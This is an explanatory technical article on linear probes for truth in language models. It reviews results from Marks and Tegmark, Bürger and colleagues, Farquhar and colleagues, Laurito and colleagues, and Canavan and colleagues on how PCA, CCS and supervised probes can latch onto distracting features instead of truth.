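Language models learn to predict text, so true and false statements might separate only because true ones are more probable. The probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. But negation reverses the relationship, and the correlation is −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false.

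Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset, "likely", of text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the Spanish translations but scored below chance on datasets where truth and probability conflict. Truth probes trained on other data did much better overall, so the models must linearly represent something relevant to truth besides the plausibility of the text.

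### Do the directions transfer between datasets?

Marks and Tegmark tested whether directions carry over by training probes on one or two datasets and scoring them on the others. They compared CCS and logistic regression, a standard supervised method, with mass-mean probing, a simpler supervised method that uses the difference $\theta$ defined above as its direction. They did not test PCA as a probe, although they had paired statements with their negations for CCS and could have run PCA on the differences within pairs.

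They introduced mass-mean probing because logistic regression can find a direction that classifies well but isn't the one along which the model represents truth. Suppose another feature varies independently of truth, but its direction partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its own direction to reduce the interference. In a mass-mean probe, the other feature averages out, because it has the same average among true and false statements. (When testing on the dataset used for training, Marks and Tegmark add a correction for such overlaps, which turns the method into linear discriminant analysis.)

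In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both number datasets classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, regardless of the probing method. The number statements and the translations share neither a topic nor a template, so a feature specific to numbers is unlikely to explain this result.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (October 2026) checked how much of the published accuracy could come from wording alone. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from the statements, without a language model, and tested them on the same transfers.

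| Trained on → tested on, accuracy (%) | Wording only | Mass-mean, 13B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both number datasets → Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and negated cities → negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities → negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| Larger than → smaller than | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The first two rows support Marks and Tegmark, since wording alone does no better than guessing. But in the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets, wording alone gives 99% and 97% accuracy. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn this without comparing the two numbers. The clear separation in the plots of these datasets could therefore reflect the size of the numbers rather than truth.

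The last row fits this reading for the 13B model. A classifier that associates large first numbers with truth would get every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the mass-mean probe gets almost all of them wrong. This also matches the 13B plot, where the two datasets separate in opposite directions. The 70B result is harder to reconcile with its plot. The two datasets separate in a common direction there, but the probe's 55% accuracy is close to guessing. Transfer from cities to negated cities is also worse for the 70B model than for the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent truth more abstractly, but these two results show that scale doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on one kind of statement will work on another.

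### Does changing the activation change the answer?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark therefore added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it from those of a true one, and checked whether the model's label changed. They scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. All the test statements were Spanish translations, and none of the probes had been trained on them.

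Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements, the effect of the intervention is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, changed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For true statements, a score of 1 means that the model labelled them "FALSE" as confidently as it labels false ones.

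| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
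| Both number datasets | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Both number datasets | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Both number datasets | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| "Likely" | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, mass-mean directions have by far the largest effects on the model's output, even though the three kinds of truth probe classify the Spanish translations about equally well. High accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a direction affects the output. In the 70B model, the methods' effects are much closer in size, and logistic regression trained on cities is slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

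The "likely" rows make the results harder to interpret, because a mass-mean direction learned from text that makes no factual claims reaches 0.70 in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 from city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are so strongly correlated in the Spanish translations. Negated translations, where the two conflict, would have been a better test. The statements are also all uncontroversial, so neither the probes nor the interventions can distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

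### Truth and polarity across the layers

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the two-feature idea into an explicit model. They describe a two-dimensional subspace with a general truth direction $t_G$ and a second direction $t_P$ that depends on polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The activation of a statement is then roughly

$$\mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

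where $\mu$ is the average for its topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Affirmative statements separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$, just as in the calculation with truth and association. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the first of these directions, which explains why such probes often fail on negated statements.

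Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. They also built a classifier that learns $t_G$ from labelled affirmative and negated statements, and it distinguished simple true statements from false ones with about 94% accuracy. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger acknowledged that $t_G$ might be a combination of other features, in which case it could fail on new kinds of text.

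Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model, whereas Poulis and colleagues examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, each explains about 33%. From layer 16, the general direction dominates and the polarity-dependent one fades. If the two directions are at right angles, the cosine formula gives about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, similar to the rotation in the Llama-2-13B plots. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

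Truth directions also worked much less well when checking a statement took several steps. In layer 25, probes trained on city statements transferred well to negations and conjunctions, but not to statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on this counting task with two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 when tested on five, while one trained on five cities reached 0.82. Most of the drop came at three cities, when the model could no longer answer by checking whether both cities were in the country. Similarly, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The harder statements are also longer, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. The tests covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

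## When does PCA find something other than truth?

PCA on contrast differences returns whatever varies most between the "yes" and "no" versions of the questions. This may not be truth, and without labels a researcher may not notice. Researchers have made PCA find something else by adding distractions to prompts, but this can also happen with ordinary datasets.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss

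Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, begin by proving that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Let $h$ be any feature that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Their first theorem concerns a probe that gives the "yes" version of each question the probability $h$ and the "no" version the probability $1 - h$. Both penalties are then zero, which is the lowest possible loss:

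$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0.$$

The second equation holds because one of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always zero. The averaging rule in CCS also gives $h$, so the probe sorts the questions exactly by this feature.

The second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Take any probe and any way of dividing the questions into two groups. Wherever the probe disagrees with the division, replace both of its probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$. The new probe produces the chosen division and has the same loss as the old one. (This requires a symmetric version of the confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 1 as well as near 0.)

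The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that they could be linear. A linear probe can use a feature only if the model's activations contain it, and few models are likely to represent whether a question has an even number of letters. The theorems also apply only to CCS. PCA does favor some features over others, because it picks the direction of greatest variance, but only experiments can show whether that direction represents truth.

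### Four changes to the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues ran four experiments on Chinchilla, T5-11B and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each experiment compared a standard prompt with an altered one, using 50 random seeds per method. The results below are for Chinchilla unless stated otherwise.

In the first experiment, both versions of each film review ended with an added word, which was "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. PCA separated the reviews by added word with high accuracy, while its accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). CCS's results depended on its random start, and many runs separated the reviews by added word perfectly. PCA still did well on a topic-classification dataset, where the top component reflected the correct answer and the second reflected the added word. The instruction-tuned T5 was also less affected by the added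 words.

In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then stated her opinion of each review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. Both PCA and CCS predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With Chinchilla and T5-11B, this took only one mention of her opinion, but with the instruction-tuned model it took several. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have detected a repeated word rather than an opinion, because the same word ("positive" or "negative") appears twice when the final answer agrees with Alice.

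In the third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. It contained examples in which she identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave her wrong answers for companies but remained accurate on other topics. PCA remained accurate on both companies and other topics, but its plot showed a separate cluster for each, which Farquhar and colleagues take as a sign that PCA was still sensitive to the change.

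In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the CCS failure with the smaller model Mistral-7B. They think Alice's bias was probably less salient in that model. PCA was 100% accurate on companies, even though the biased examples reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers about companies from 96% to 39%. PCA therefore recovered correct answers that the model no longer gave, which is the purpose of looking for latent knowledge.

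The fourth experiment compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without adding a distracting feature. One prompt was a plain question and answer, another added instructions to read questions literally and avoid myths, and the last said that a Professor Smith had received those instructions. Accuracy was lowest with the plain prompt, especially for PCA. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on such details of the prompt.

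Laurito and colleagues saw a similar effect in Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements. PCA scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with each of the others, but a supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts. This suggests that the activations contained the relevant information in every case, and that the wording affected how salient it was.

### Why Alice's opinion displaces truth

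This can happen in the four-question example if the activations have another coordinate, for agreement with Alice. Suppose this coordinate is 3 when a text's answer matches Alice's and −3 when it doesn't. Changing the answer from "yes" to "no" reverses whether it matches Alice's, so the coordinate changes sign within each pair, just as the truth coordinate does.

| Question | True answer | Alice's answer | Contrast difference, truth | Contrast difference, Alice |
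|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 2 | −6 |
| 3 | No | Yes | −2 | 6 |
| 4 | No | No | −2 | −6 |

The variance is 4 along the truth axis and 36 along the Alice axis, and the two are uncorrelated. The top principal component is therefore the Alice axis, and the second is the truth axis. PCA puts questions 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

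Normalisation doesn't help, because Alice says "yes" to half of the questions and her agreement averages out to zero. Subtracting within each pair doubles the agreement feature instead of removing it. The consistency term in CCS also doesn't help, since the two members of each pair have opposite scores along both axes. Whether PCA finds truth depends on how large the agreement feature is. If it were only 0.5 instead of 3, its contrast differences would be 1 and −1, and PCA would still find truth.

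### Why a shared word doesn't cancel

"Banana" is more puzzling. It appears in both versions of a question, so subtraction should remove it, as it removes the topic. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as the extra word together with the answer. If so, the difference between "yes" and "no" depends on which word follows.

Let $g_B$ be the shift from the "no" activation to the "yes" activation in texts ending with "Banana", and $g_S$ the same shift for "Shed", leaving truth aside. Each word appears in half of the pairs, so normalisation subtracts the average shift, $(g_B + g_S)/2$. What remains is

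$$\frac{g_B - g_S}{2} \text{ for "Banana"}, \qquad -\frac{g_B - g_S}{2} \text{ for "Shed"}.$$

The contrast differences thus form two clusters, at plus and minus half the gap between the two shifts.

In the original example, the answer-word coordinate was 4 for every "yes" version and −4 for every "no" version. Suppose it is instead 6 and −6 with "Banana" and 2 and −2 with "Shed". The averages are still 4 and −4, but after normalisation the contrast difference is 4 for "Banana" and −4 for "Shed". The variance of these differences is 16, compared with 4 for truth, so PCA separates "Banana" from "Shed" rather than true from false.

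The experiment's design may have made this more likely. Farquhar and colleagues put the extra word after the answer and read the activation at the last token, which was part of the extra word.

### Unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers

Normalisation can also remove the difference between true and false statements, as Angsten and Hays (2023) explain in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. If "yes" is the correct answer to every question, all the "yes" versions are true and all the "no" versions are false. Subtracting each group's average then removes this difference along with the effect of the answer word.

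The effect is smaller when the imbalance is only partial. Suppose that "yes" is correct for a share $p$ of the questions. Before centring, the difference along the truth axis is 2 for these questions and −2 for the rest, with an average of $2(2p - 1)$. The variance is

$$4 - 4(2p - 1)^2 = 4 \times 4p(1 - p).$$

Imbalance therefore multiplies the variance along truth by $4p(1 - p)$, which is 1 for a balanced set, 0.64 at $p = 0.8$, 0.36 at $p = 0.9$ and 0 at $p = 1$. In a balanced set, truth has a variance of 4, so PCA would pick it over a competing feature with a variance of 2. At $p = 0.9$, truth has a variance of only 1.44, and PCA would pick the competing feature.

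Even if PCA finds the right direction, its threshold at zero becomes less reliable. At $p = 0.9$, centring puts the "yes" questions at 0.4 and the "no" questions at −3.6. A little noise would push many of the "yes" questions below zero. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but it still falls if PCA picks the wrong direction.

Angsten and Hays tested CCS, not PCA, on datasets that Burns and colleagues had used, and discarded examples to make the labels imbalanced. For film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. For RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the drop became considerable at 10/90. They found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets, so the size of the drop depends on more than the proportion of labels.

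### When the answers also differ in sentiment

A competing feature can also come from the questions themselves. PCA and CCS both do little better than chance on COPA, a dataset of common-sense questions about which of two statements is the more likely cause or effect of a given event.

Schouten and Bloem found that the examples with the strongest scores along the leading direction of their eigenproblem method contrasted a bad event with a good one. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The two choices differ in sentiment as well as plausibility, and the model apparently represents the difference in sentiment more strongly.

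The second direction separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones with 70% accuracy. PCA shows the same pattern at the answer token, where its top component reaches 54% accuracy and its second reaches 71%. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples only for their own method, so PCA's top component may not represent exactly the same feature. On RTE, PCA's accuracy also rises from 49% for the top component to 68% for the second.

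### Could researchers pick out truth afterwards?

Burns suggested in 2022 that a model might have only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Results on COPA offer some support for this, because truth seems to be the second principal component there, but Schouten and Bloem needed labels to recognise it.

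Farquhar and colleagues expect that many features could be mistaken for truth. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A group that believes a statement normally rejects its negation, so these features would be as consistent as truth. Adding further logical requirements to the method might exclude "Banana", but not a coherent set of beliefs. Their view and Burns's more hopeful one are both conjectures about how models work. The experiments with Alice don't settle which is right, since the methods may have detected a repeated word.

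Laurito and colleagues propose a more limited remedy, which is to remove distracting features before looking for truth:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. Truth largely cancels, while features that both texts share, such as the topic or an extra word, remain.
2. Group pairs with similar averages using a clustering algorithm.
3. Normalise the "yes" and "no" activations separately within each cluster.
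4. Run PCA or CCS as usual.

In the "Banana" example, the "yes"–"no" shift is 12 throughout one cluster and 4 throughout the other, so subtracting each cluster's own averages removes it completely. The same should work for Alice if the clusters separate the reviews she calls positive from those she calls negative. The results for Mistral-7B were mixed:

| Accuracy on sentiment (%) | PCA | PCA with clusters | CCS | CCS with clusters | Supervised probe |
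|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra words | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation improved PCA by 30 points with random words. With Alice's opinion, it improved PCA by only one point, compared with 21 for CCS. It made no difference to PCA's sensitivity to prompt wording on CommonClaim. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't address how to tell a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Unequal labels could also cause trouble, because if nearly all the questions in one cluster have the same answer, normalising that cluster removes most of its truth signal.

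### Tests with Llama 3.1

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested PCA, CCS and several forms of prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. Each method had to identify the correct one of two proposed solutions to a school maths problem. They then added a cue to one randomly chosen solution. For the sycophancy cue, they stated in the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. The other cues changed the solution's punctuation or tense.

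The sycophancy cue reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and altering the tense changed it by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest this was because the professor's opinion was the most salient of the three cues. They also found that cluster-wise normalisation did not appreciably improve PCA or CCS when the sycophancy cue was present.

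Another test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements labelled independently for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the political leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the same was true of every method, including ordinary PCA, except ensembles that combined the scores of the first 128 or 256 principal components. Some ensembles set each component's sign to agree with the majority of earlier components, while others gave more weight to components that did well on an easy labelled task.

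The ensembles' success on LIAR suggests that the lower components contained usable information about factual correctness. But the ensembles didn't help on Civil Comments, where the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit and the predictions tended to track toxicity instead. Rescaling the components to have equal variance didn't help either, and it made the ensembles less accurate on the maths problems with the sycophancy cue, so high variance seems to be a somewhat useful guide to truth.

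Some statements have no correct answer for PCA to find. Canavan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on a mix of maths solutions and political value judgements. An ideal method would give the value judgements intermediate scores, so nearly all the variance in scores would come from the maths. The maths contributed less than 60% of the variance for every method without labels for the mixed dataset. A share of 50% would mean that scores for the two kinds of statement were equally spread out. Some label-free methods mainly separated maths from politics.

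The tests on unbalanced maths data only partly fit the variance formula. The formula predicts that PCA should fail to find truth when the training solutions are all correct or all wrong, but PCA got much worse only when they were all correct, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. One possible explanation is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more clearly wrong than others. This variation would survive normalisation and could still lie along the truth direction.

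Results were worse on a more realistic task, distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reports that label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, none of these methods had an AUROC above 0.75. A supervised probe trained only on statements comparing two numbers reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.
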